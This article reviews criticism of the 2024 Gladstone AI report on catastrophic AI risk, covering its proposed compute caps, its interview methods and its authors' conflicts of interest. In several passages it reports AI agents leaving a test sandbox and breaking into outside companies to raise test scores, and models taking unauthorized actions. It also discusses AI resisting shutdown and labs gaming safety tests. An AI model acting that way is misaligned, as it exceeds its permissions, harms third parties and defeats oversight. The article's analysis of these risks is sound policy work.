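# Criticism of the Gladstone AI report on catastrophic AI risk, and its authors' replies

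## What the report proposed and whose views it stated

Gladstone AI is a small American company that briefs and trains government officials on artificial intelligence. In March 2024, when it had four people, it published *Defense in Depth*, a plan for preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. The US State Department had paid for it. The plan called for a federal agency to license the training of powerful AI models, a legal limit on the computing power used to train any one model, and possible prison terms for people who release such models for anyone to download. Critics called it alarmist, unscientific, impractical and hostile to open research, and some doubted that its authors were independent. The authors, brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris and former Defense Department official Mark Beall, answered some of the objections in interviews and online. Much of the dispute is about what the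 plan proposed, how firmly, and on whose behalf.

### The commission

The Harris brothers had founded an AI company in 2016, but changed their plans after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Jeremie Harris recalled in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that GPT-3 convinced them that larger models would keep bringing large gains in ability and that Washington needed to know. They began briefing officials in 2021. According to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024), many of those officials agreed that the risks were significant but told the brothers that another department was responsible for dealing with them.

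Late in 2021 they found that the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation did have the responsibility. Its teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the bureau, and in October 2022 it put out a tender for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

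Accounts differ on when the report was commissioned. Gladstone's announcement, which beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* quotes, gives October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Time and GZERO Media give November. The most likely explanation is that some count from the tender and others from the award, and the difference doesn't affect the dispute. Sources also disagree on when the company was founded. GZERO Media implies 2021, but federal registration data in HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai* list 23 August 2022, and VentureBeat also gives 2022. If the registration is right, the company was about two months old when the tender came out, although its founders had been giving briefings for longer.

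The authors spent thirteen months on the plan and consulted more than two hundred people. They delivered it on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March, by which time Beall had left to start a political action committee. Time counted 247 pages in the document sent to the department. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the full text section by section in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), counted 284, or 161 without the acknowledgements and references. Neither explains the difference. Many readers will have seen only the 13-page executive summary, which omits most of the detail that people later argued about.

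### Two risks and five lines of effort

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, use "catastrophic" for events up to and including human extinction. They describe two categories of risk, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization risk is the danger that people use AI for catastrophic attacks, for instance by having it design a pathogen or run a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Loss-of-control risk is the danger that an AI system becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. They tie this second risk mainly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that outperforms humans in all economically and strategically relevant domains. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and it might resist being switched off because it can't achieve anything while it is off.

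The two risks call for different defenses, but the authors trace both to the same pressures. The frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that build the most advanced general-purpose AI, are racing one another, which rewards speed over security. Weak security makes it easier for a foreign state to steal a model and use it against the United States. As the means of building advanced AI spread, more people can misuse it or lose control of it.

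The plan proposes five "lines of effort" that overlap on purpose. The overlap follows the principle of "defense in depth", which holds that several imperfect barriers protect better than a single one that might fail.

The executive branch would first put interim safeguards in place within one to three years. It would set up an AI Observatory to follow the field, impose temporary safety and security rules on developers, create a task force to oversee those rules, and tighten controls on the supply of advanced chips. Meanwhile, the government would train its own staff, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans for AI emergencies. It would also develop technical standards and fund research on making advanced systems safe. Over four years or more, Congress would replace the interim rules with a permanent regulator and a law of civil and criminal liability. That law could include emergency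 powers. By Mowshowitz's account, these range from suspending one developer's license to a general moratorium, with a right to sue for damages if the emergency proves unfounded. The United States would also try to write the same safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to check compliance and a group of allied countries to control the supply chain.

Much of this is administrative and drew little anger. Mowshowitz thought the plan's computing limits were far too strict, but he did not object to the observatory or the staff training, and he thought the research funding was worth attempting.

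### The proposals that drew most fire

To train a model, a developer runs a program that adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The authors call such models "open-access", and many of their critics say "open source". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros, for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

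Governments can regulate AI models by training compute in two ways. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies, such as reporting to the government or getting a license. A compute cap is an amount above which training a model is illegal.

Harris and colleagues recommend that Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and issue licenses. Developers would need its permission to train and deploy models above a compute threshold, and a higher cap would ban training above it altogether. The agency would set both levels. It could raise the cap as evidence accumulated that the strongest existing models were safe, or lower it if those models turned out to have dangerous abilities. The report illustrates the cap with an example level but does not recommend one. Time described the example as just above the compute used to train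 GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, while Mowshowitz read the example figures as putting GPT-4 itself over the line. In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, Edouard Harris wrote that all such numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations".

The illustration uses what the authors call the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a model equal to the current best from scratch. In its simplest form, this is the training compute the model requires divided by the number of operations the actor's chips can perform in a month. Regulators can therefore lengthen the timeline by limiting the chips an actor can collect. The authors' example aims for 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions, which would give the government time to notice and respond. They expected regulators to choose their own target.

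The report proposes strict interim rules before the four-year horizon for the new agency. Mowshowitz found that these are meant to be mostly the same as the later system. The executive branch would introduce them under existing law if it could. The report names four statutes that might serve, among them the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It acknowledges that these might not apply, and as a fallback it proposes asking the labs to comply voluntarily.

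The wording on model weights is softer. According to Time, the authors say the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with violations possibly punishable by jail. Read strictly, that only asks the government to consider a ban, but Edouard Harris told Time it was "an extremely challenging recommendation to make", and other parts of the plan would restrict publication with less hedging. Developers of models in the upper licensed tier would have to protect the weights from theft, and Mowshowitz reasonably inferred that they could not do so and also post the weights online. The proposed civil liability rules also include a duty to safeguard weights. A developer of a large enough model could therefore lose the freedom to publish it even if Congress never passed a separate ban. Critics who treated the restriction as a real proposal read the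 report correctly, though those who left out "consider" and "possibly" overstated the part about prison.

The most tentative of the contested proposals is that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that improves algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute produces. Efficiency gains are a problem for any rule written in FLOP. If a better method halves the compute a given model needs, the breakout timeline also halves, and a model that once required a license may fall below the threshold. The report says it could eventually "become impractical to mitigate advanced AI proliferation through compute concentrations at all". It concedes that blocking publication might damage the American AI industry and might prove unfeasible. Mowshowitz notes that the discussion of publication controls mentions FlashAttention, a faster way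 to carry out a core calculation in language models, and AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task in steps. Both are published and widely used, so the idea reaches well into ordinary research.

In the executive summary, the authors call their specific recommendations "semi-flexible" and write that some "may be flawed" and need vetting by experts. They also call the plan the most complete framework yet proposed.

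### Whose views

A notice on the report's first page describes the work as "produced for review by the United States Department of State". It states that the authors are responsible for the contents and that their views do not reflect those of the department or the US government.

The government's few public remarks are consistent with the notice. The State Department did not answer Time's requests for comment. Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* (2024) that an official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson called President Biden's executive order on AI the most significant action any government had taken on the subject, and said the administration would keep urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.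 In the remarks Egan quotes, she neither endorsed nor rejected any of Gladstone's proposals.

The order she was praising, which Biden issued on 30 October 2023, was much milder. It required developers to share safety test results and other critical information with the government, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2024). Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that federal policy used compute thresholds to trigger extra transparency and regulatory requirements. It set no level above which training became illegal, so Gladstone's proposed compute cap went well beyond existing policy.

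Disclaimers are routine in commissioned work. This one keeps the department's purchase of advice from counting as agreement, but it is not evidence that the department disagreed. The contract does show that one bureau thought the question worth $250,000. The bureau had asked for help with the fairly narrow decision of whether to add AI to its list of monitored risks, and it received a program for the whole federal government. It could not have carried out the most contested parts by itself, since a licensing agency and new crimes need an act of Congress. The international proposals fall most naturally to the State Department.

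In October 2022, the month of the Gladstone tender, the department also asked its International Security Advisory Board to study how AI would affect arms control and nonproliferation. The board's 68-page report came out on 16 November 2023 and warned that AI would probably lower the barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons. The board's members are independent experts, so their report, like Gladstone's, is advice to the department and not a statement of its policy. If anything, the board is closer to the department than Gladstone was, because it is the department's own advisory body and Gladstone was an outside contractor. The headline of Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) still attributed the warning to a "State report".

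Some coverage also overstated the government's role in Gladstone's plan. The main headlines at Time and CNN accurately used the word "commissioned", but CDO Magazine's *AI Poses “Extinction Level” Threat, Needs Dedicated Agency* (2024) called it a "US Govt Authorized Report", which suggests an approval that nobody had given. Even Mowshowitz, a careful reader, called it a "government report" in places. He wrote that the government's backing might give people new to these arguments "social permission" to take them seriously. The label can also work against the plan, because a proposal to jail people for publishing software is more alarming as government policy than as advice from a four-person contractor.

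There is no public evidence that the department acted on the report. When Time asked whether the bureau had decided to add AI to the risks it monitors, the department did not respond. The bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund did later offer $2 million for AI work in *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, a funding call with a deadline of 31 May 2024. *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, due that November, offered another $4 million. The fund, by then part of a renamed Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, repeated that offer with a deadline of 21 July 2026.

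These grants show that the department's nonproliferation staff came to treat AI as part of their work, which was roughly the question in the tender. Gladstone's report may not have been the reason, because a bureau worried enough about AI to commission the study in 2022 might well have funded such projects without it. The grants were also for laboratory security and managing the risks of molecular models, which are very different from the licensing agency and cap on compute that the report proposed.

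## Objections to the evidence and to the authors' independence

Prison terms and a ban on the largest training runs are worth considering only if the danger is close and very large, and several early critics thought Gladstone had not shown that it was. Others suspected that the authors had reached their conclusions before consulting anyone.

### The charge of alarmism

David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gave one of the milder verdicts. In Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, an article for the news site TheStreet, he saw "a lot of hype" but also a lot of real threats. He thought AGI was still a long way off, since current models made things up and carried biases, and he didn't want people to forget harms such as deepfakes. Yet he liked the proposal to secure the AI supply chain and saw good policy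 ideas in all five lines of effort. A person can consistently doubt that AGI is coming and still want labs to guard their models against theft. The compute cap is harder for such a person to defend, because the authors justify it mainly by the risk of losing control of a very capable system.

Krietzberg was harsher. He called AGI the "glaring hole" in the report, because the gravest warnings concern a technology that doesn't exist and that many experts think never will. He also noted the authors' concession that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. They rely instead on theory, guided by experiments on weaker systems, and admit that this has "significant limitations". Krietzberg also quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, who had said the year before, about extinction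 warnings in general, that "there's no science in X risk."

Nobody can produce direct evidence about a system that hasn't been built, so the authors are right that the lack of it favors neither side. But they were the ones proposing new criminal offenses, and a lack of evidence on both sides is a weak basis for creating them.

Krietzberg's complaint that the plan mentions evidence without exploring it is fair to the plan but less fair to Harris and colleagues, who gave more of their argument in a companion study. The plan's executive summary opens with the claim that AI is creating risks like those of weapons of mass destruction, and cites four sources for it: a mathematical paper on why optimal policies tend to seek power, a 2022 tweet by Jack Clark and Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, both leaders of Anthropic, and the companion study, Harris, Harris and Beall's *Survey of AI Technologies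 and AI R&D Trajectories* (2023). The 128-page survey goes through the reasoning at length, with cases such as an OpenAI agent that learned to pile up points in a boat-racing game without finishing the race.

The plan also names two prominent skeptics: Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team. Both consider the risk of extinction from AI very low. The authors reply that many other mainstream researchers disagree and that this makes the concern credible, and they promise to give their evidence later. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is real, wrote that these competing appeals to authority leave the reader with "exactly nothing useful".

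That is a little too severe. The list of names can't settle how large the risk is, but it shows that the worry isn't fringe. Egan noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, has put the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10%. Such a split among the field's leading figures is a good enough reason for a government bureau to study the question, which is what the State Department was paying for, but a poor reason to go straight to a licensing regime.

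The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticized the authors' outlook. According to VentureBeat, she pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the "paperclip maximizer" a "very deep and interesting question". This is a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and ends up converting everything, including people, into more of them. Harris made the comment on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who fear an AI catastrophe. Someone can find a thought experiment interesting without expecting it to happen, and where a belief came from doesn't decide whether it is true. But her point matters for the interviews, because people who already held a view chose whom to speak to and which remarks to quote.

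### What two hundred conversations can show

News stories tended to describe the more than two hundred people the authors consulted as experts, which makes the number easy to misread. The authors' list includes cloud providers, AI safety organizations, officials from three governments, security and computing specialists, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs. The authors did not publish how many people belonged to each group or how many held any given view.

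They published quotations and paraphrases instead, without naming the speakers or their employers. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) collected several. One person worried about a "lax approach to safety" at their lab, which they attributed to a reluctance to slow the work. Another feared that their lab couldn't contain the AGI it expected to build soon. A source with "direct knowledge" of one lab judged that it was gaming its safety tests. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, which may teach the model to hide a dangerous behavior without removing it.

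Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of those interviewed thought their lab was unprepared. He counted three alarmed insiders in the passage he was reviewing, out of about 200 people, and observed that three would not be so bad if the other 197 thought things were fine. A skeptic could reasonably assume that the authors had quoted the three most worried people they met. He said he knew from other sources that many lab employees did have these worries and that the labs were not taking enough precautions, but he complained that the report gave nobody else a reason to believe this.

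He was right, but many of those 200 people didn't work at a lab, so the worried insiders should be counted as a share of those who did. Three worried insiders would be 10% of 30 lab workers but 3% of 100, and readers can't tell which total is closer.

A single truthful witness would be enough to establish some of the report's claims, such as the one in a story Mowshowitz discusses, in which a lab tested a new autonomous agent with no monitoring. But outsiders can't check the witness. Other claims are about how common something is, and those do need counting. For example, the authors write that "many" frontier labs have inadequate security in the private judgment of "many of their own technical staff".

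Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the project had become "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organizations would avoid catastrophe. Such a clearing house is valuable, but his description also closely fits a biased sample, because worried researchers have a reason to seek it out that contented ones lack.

He had a good explanation for the anonymity, which was that many of the sources believed they would lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. But this explains only why the authors withheld names. They could have included a table showing how many lab employees they interviewed, and what share thought their employer's security inadequate, without exposing anyone.

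Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment on the report but said a post on X "sums my take up". VentureBeat took this to be "presumably about the unscientific nature of the survey", so his exact objection is uncertain. A commenter on the post wrote that a Twitter poll would have been more representative. Such a poll would have reached very few people with inside knowledge of a frontier lab, though it would have shown how many people responded.

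Jeremie Harris gave his fullest account of the method to GZERO Media. He said that he and his colleagues already knew the field's main contributors, many of them personally, and set out to reach "all of the key pockets of informed opinion". These included lab leaders and skeptics of AI risk as well as worried researchers. Within the labs they spoke to executives and to policy, safety and capabilities teams (capabilities teams make models more powerful). They also visited universities in the United States and Britain, met AI auditing firms and civil society groups, and held workshops where experts on weapons of mass destruction from across the government "red-team[ed]" the draft, or tried to find its weaknesses.

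This answers the suspicion that the authors spoke only to people who agreed with them. Choosing interviewees to cover every camp is a good way to learn what opinions exist, but it can't show how common each one is. The account also leaves out what the skeptics said and whether they changed anything. The workshops are hard to weigh without knowing which criticisms the officials made and which ones the authors accepted. Weapons experts would be well placed to judge a scenario about a pathogen, but probably less able to judge a forecast about AGI.

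The brothers continued in the same way after publication. In June 2024 they told The Washington Times (2024) that lab employees took laptops to Starbucks to work on models. They also described a security official who was sure that China had stolen nothing, because no Chinese model had appeared that matched his lab's. The official's reasoning was bad, since a thief would have reason to hide the theft. But Edouard Harris also said that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", which an anecdote about complacency doesn't establish. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously.

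### The estimates for 2024

The report's most striking numbers came from a much smaller group, technical staff at frontier labs. The authors asked them how likely they thought it was that an AI incident in 2024 could lead to "global and irreversible effects", and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. According to Krietzberg, the authors meant the question as a check on the labs' public forecasts, since they recognized that companies "may also face incentives to exaggerate" how soon their systems would become powerful. It was a weak check because the people answering worked for the same companies, and someone who joins a lab to build AGI probably already believes that AGI is possible and important.

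Krietzberg also reports a post on X in which Harris (Krietzberg doesn't say which brother) said they had asked only "5-10" people. That is at most about one in twenty of those consulted. Harris called the 20% "slightly more anomalous", but said the people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case. With so few respondents, "every case" may mean two or three people. If the 20% was an outlier, the next highest answer would be more useful, but the range doesn't show it.

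The wording is a bigger problem, because "could lead to" is weaker than "will cause", and an effect can be global and irreversible without being a catastrophe. Mowshowitz asked whether it would count if AI swung a presidential election. He then used a definition he attributed to Anthropic, at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, and his own estimate for 2024 fell at the low end of the range. Someone thinking of human extinction would presumably have answered very differently. The authors warned that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

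No event in 2024 plainly fit the description, but one quiet year is very weak evidence that the respondents were wrong. If the true chance was 20%, a quiet year would still follow four times out of five, and if it was 4%, 96 times out of 100. A reader who began 2024 thinking it equally likely that the chance was 20% and that it was zero should, after a quiet year, give the 20% figure a probability of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 44%, down from 50%. The same calculation for the 4% figure gives 49%.

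A 4% chance every year would add up to a 34% chance over ten years, and a 20% chance to 89%. In a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Neither figure was for a single year. Either Gladstone's respondents had a much milder event in mind, or they were far more frightened than the rest of their field. Nobody can tell which from the published range, so it is best treated as a sign that a few insiders were seriously worried.

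### A small firm and a super PAC

The plan recommended more AI education and training for officials, which was Gladstone's own business. The founders were already running such courses for senior national security and defense staff a year before ChatGPT came out. They told VentureBeat that their next big push would be to brief policymakers on actions consistent with the plan. A government that took their advice would therefore need more of what they offered. This is common among consultants, and training is a small part of a plan whose main proposals would bring a four-person company no obvious income. Gladstone still had a financial interest in the training recommendation, and readers were entitled to know about it.

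Jeremie Harris said that the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis", and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organizations with "a vested interest in the outcome". He has also said that he and his co-founders started the company because Washington lacked advice that was independent of both big technology companies and ideological groups. If he is right, nobody paid Gladstone to reach its conclusions. But his answer doesn't address the company's own interests. The lack of outside funding also doesn't make the founders neutral, since they started Gladstone because they were alarmed about AI.

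The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) made the ideological objection most forcefully. It tied the report to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and in which fear of an AI catastrophe has become prominent. Edouard Harris denied being an effective altruist. The article pointed to his years on LessWrong and to an earlier collaboration with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for especially bleak forecasts. It couldn't establish what that work had been, and Harris didn't respond to its request to clarify. Mowshowitz, who shares many of the same worries, wrote that effective altruists had neither funded Gladstone nor been linked to it. The article's evidence does suggest that Harris shared some of the movement's views on AI. The article also accused the "doomers" of believing that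 AI will become conscious, but that criticism doesn't apply to the report, which defines AGI by what a system can do.

Mark Beall's conduct is harder to reconcile with neutrality. He had been Gladstone's chief executive, and in January 2024 he was already posting that safeguards were needed before "an AI 9/11". On 11 March, the day the report came out, he launched Americans for AI Safety, which he co-founded with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant. Beall described the group as bipartisan and called it the first super PAC devoted to AI safety. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Beall said the group had secured its first investments and planned to raise millions of dollars.

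Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the PAC ran "entirely independently from Gladstone" and that Gladstone had no part in the timing of the PAC's launch. Beall himself linked the two, praising the company's "academic paper", saying that "now, the real work begins", and calling on Congress to pass a first law.

Harris's reply may be entirely true, but it doesn't settle the main question, which is when Beall began planning the PAC. The authors had delivered the report only two weeks before the launch, and Beall had investors by launch day. He was probably preparing a campaign for AI legislation while still finishing a government-funded study that recommended such legislation. Neither man said whether the State Department knew, and Beall didn't name the investors in his remarks to VentureBeat.

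The Daily Beast wrote that the report "appears to have doubled as a promotional effort" for the PAC. The shared date helped the PAC get noticed. But there is no sign that anyone distorted the findings to suit the PAC, and someone who sincerely believed them might well have founded one. The episode makes Beall look like an advocate, which is a reason to check his claims more carefully. The State Department also distanced itself somewhat from the report, telling The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" and that people in the field differed on how urgent the risk was.

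### Later evidence

Since 2024, lab employees have put their names to some of the worries that Gladstone attributed to anonymous sources. In June of that year, current and former staff published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that listed among the risks a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* reports that the letter had 13 signers, who called on the companies to foster a culture of criticism. That fits Jeremie Harris's explanation of why his sources wouldn't speak publicly. But neither the signers nor his sources can represent the labs' whole staff.

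The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was on a much larger scale. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. The signers asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) compares the number of signers from each company with its staff count on LinkedIn, the kind of tally he had found lacking in Gladstone's report.

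| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares don't show what proportion of staff are worried, because some worried people don't sign letters and the staff totals presumably include people who don't work on research. The signers also asked only for the option to slow down, which doesn't commit them to licensing or a compute cap. The letter helps Gladstone most on the race between labs. The signers wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It is weaker evidence about what lab staff thought in 2024, because much happened between the letter and 2024.

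One of those events came a week before the letter. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Models under test at Anthropic also took unauthorized actions outside the company, and according to Nolan, both companies paused some training while they investigated.

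These incidents bear directly on the anonymous complaint about weak containment. They also fit the plan's warning that capable models might manipulate their own evaluations. The authors could no longer write as flatly that evidence about dangerous behavior was missing, because these systems had pursued a goal by means nobody had asked for. But the agents were not AGI, and they did not escape "all human efforts" to contain them, which is how the report defines loss of control. The incidents make loss of control easier to believe in, but they don't show how likely it is.

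In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Jeremie Harris had told Perrigo something similar in 2024 about the people who followed the risks most closely, but readers then had to rely on his word.

Harris and colleagues made a testable forecast about weaponization in the survey they submitted on 3 November 2023. They gave examples of dangerous abilities, including carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design bioweapons, and directing swarms of autonomous agents, and thought it "very likely" that AI systems would show at least some of these within three years.

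OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins more than three months before that period ended. One target was the AI company Hugging Face, and Marks wrote that nobody had asked the models to attack real companies. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise says that frontier models with "remarkable cyber capabilities" have already arrived.

Breaking into a company falls short of crashing the North American power grid, one of Gladstone's examples, and the accounts of these incidents describe no catastrophic attack. Even so, the cyber part of the forecast has proved more accurate than critics who dismissed the report as hype would have expected. The break-ins have no bearing on the bioweapons forecast, which needs separate evidence.

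## Objections to a legal limit on computing power

Gladstone mainly proposed regulating computing power. The limit it proposed would have changed the industry more than any other part of the plan, because it could have stopped the leading labs from training their next models.

### The case for a cap

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and chips. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* quotes a research paper that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that officials can find a large data center, keep chips away from a particular buyer, and count how many a buyer has. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated, so a government needs to control only a few points in it.

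Harris and colleagues also saw chips as the bottleneck. According to Time, they thought regulating the spread of this hardware might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety from AI. They wanted the government to explore granting export licenses only for chips with built-in monitoring, which could reveal whether someone was using them for a large training run.

A lab that slows down by itself expects its rivals to pass it. A legal cap would stop every lab at the same point, so none would lose its place by spending time on safety. Chip controls alone can't do this. The authors wrote that a cap might "moderate race dynamics between all AI developers". They also thought it might slow the development of faster chips, presumably because customers would have less use for them.

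Jeremie Harris described the plan more mildly, telling GZERO Media that the question wasn't how to stop AI development, and that on-chip monitoring and software safeguards would allow targeted rules with the smallest possible burden on industry. That fairly describes the licensing and chip monitoring, but not the cap, which would have stopped the leading companies from building larger models until the agency raised the limit.

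### Where the example put GPT-4

Mowshowitz listed the plan's example compute thresholds in *On the Gladstone Report* and suggested higher ones. The table gives the training compute, in FLOP, at which each tier begins.

| Tier | Main consequence | Gladstone's example | Mowshowitz's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lighter duties, including a test of ability | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 3 | Strict safety and security duties | 10^24 | 10^25 at the lowest, more likely 10^26 |
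| 4 | No training allowed | 10^25 | 10^27 at the lowest, more likely 10^28 |

The estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is about twice the threshold for the example ban. Mowshowitz also put Google's Gemini Ultra in the banned tier, along with Inflection-2, which only just qualified, and presumably Anthropic's Claude 3. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell in Tier 3. According to the Gladstone report, a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights could create a significant national security risk. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody could undo such a leak, but he doubted that leaking GPT-3.5 would do much harm.

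These figures don't fit Time's description of the example cap as "just above" GPT-4. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's training compute, so the authors may have used a lower estimate, or Time may have had a different level in mind. In discussing the plan's interim measures, Mowshowitz mentions a voluntary pause at 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's estimated compute. Either way, the example cap would have left the labs little or no room to build larger models. Time reported that some companies were already planning to use 10 or 100 times more computing power for their next systems.

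Mowshowitz objected that a ban at 10^25 FLOP would mean "going actively backwards". Regulators would have to either withdraw the existing models or give OpenAI and Google a legal monopoly by letting those models stay on sale while nobody else could train an equal. He thought someone could argue that the next generation was too dangerous to build, but he saw no such case against models that people were already using.

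His own minimum of 10^27 FLOP is about 48 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. It would have allowed a tenfold increase over GPT-4 but blocked a hundredfold one. He chose it as the lowest cap he considered sane and realistic, rather than deriving it from a model of the danger, so it reflects politics as much as safety.

### How many chips make a GPT-4

The example levels are easier to understand with the 18-month breakout timeline for GPT-4 worked out.

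Nvidia rated its H100, the leading AI chip when the report came out, at about 989 trillion operations a second for the kind of arithmetic that training needs. If a real training run achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip performs roughly 1.9 × 10^22 operations in that time. Performing 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 18 months would therefore take about 1,100 chips.

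To keep an actor 18 months away from GPT-4, then, the government would have to limit it to fewer than about 1,100 H100s. The authors used worst-case assumptions, which would make the permitted number smaller. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. By the same arithmetic, those chips could match GPT-4's training compute in less than two days, although no company could spread the work across them so perfectly.

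The calculation also helps explain why the lower tiers start so far below GPT-4. A cluster of 1,100 chips would pass 10^23 FLOP in under three days, 10^24 in 26 days and 10^25 in about eight and a half months. A developer working toward a model on the scale of GPT-4 would thus come under the agency's rules almost at once, and officials would have more than a year to respond. The lower tiers can give early warning even if the models in them are harmless.

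But an alarm requires only a duty to report. The authors proposed the Tier 4 ban for a different reason. They considered models of that size too likely to escape control, though by their own account they had no direct evidence for that. Someone could accept the whole breakout argument and the licensing that goes with it, and still reject the ban.

### Examples and recommendations

Mowshowitz wasn't the only one to object to the numbers. He praised Ben Brooks for reading the report before criticizing it. Brooks has led public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and is now a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to his AI Frontiers profile.

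Edouard Harris, the report's lead author, answered them both in a comment that appears under Mowshowitz's article and on Harris's own LessWrong page. He said his correction to Mowshowitz also applied to "most of Brooks's commentary". He wrote that the numbers were only meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of levels. AI was changing so quickly, he said, that any specific number might soon be out of date, so the plan gave the regulator broad freedom to set its own. He added that the report repeated this warning in several places.

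The executive summary supports Harris. In it, he and his colleagues call the 18-month scheme an "example regulatory regime" and leave the real thresholds to regulators. They delivered that text to the State Department before any critic had seen the numbers, so Harris didn't invent the distinction between example and real thresholds afterward.

Mowshowitz accepted the correction and said he was sad to have missed it. But he thought the warning needed to appear wherever a reader might see the numbers on their own. Even then, he expected people to treat the example as a proposal, and he saw "some truth in that", because authors should choose examples close to what they would actually do. Time's article, for instance, correctly introduces the cap as an example but later refers to "proposed rules against training AI systems larger than GPT-4".

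As Harris replied, the report did not recommend a ban at 10^25 FLOP, and critics who said it did were wrong. His reply doesn't remove the objection, though, because the authors chose the 18-month target and the assumptions for their illustration, which produced a ban at about the level of models already on sale. They could have used a different target if they thought this was too strict, and if they thought it was about right, Mowshowitz and Brooks had understood them well enough.

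The dispute over numbers rests on a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. In another LessWrong comment, about forecasts of AGI, Harris argued that in decisions about what to do, the burden should probably fall on "advocates of non-action". Brooks took nearly the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an August 2025 essay about open models in general, writing that restrictions "should be a last resort, not a first resort". Harris's principle works well for cheap precautions such as an observatory or contingency plans. It is much less persuasive for a cap, because stopping the development of a useful technology also sacrifices large benefits, and someone has to justify that loss.

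### A limit that has to keep falling

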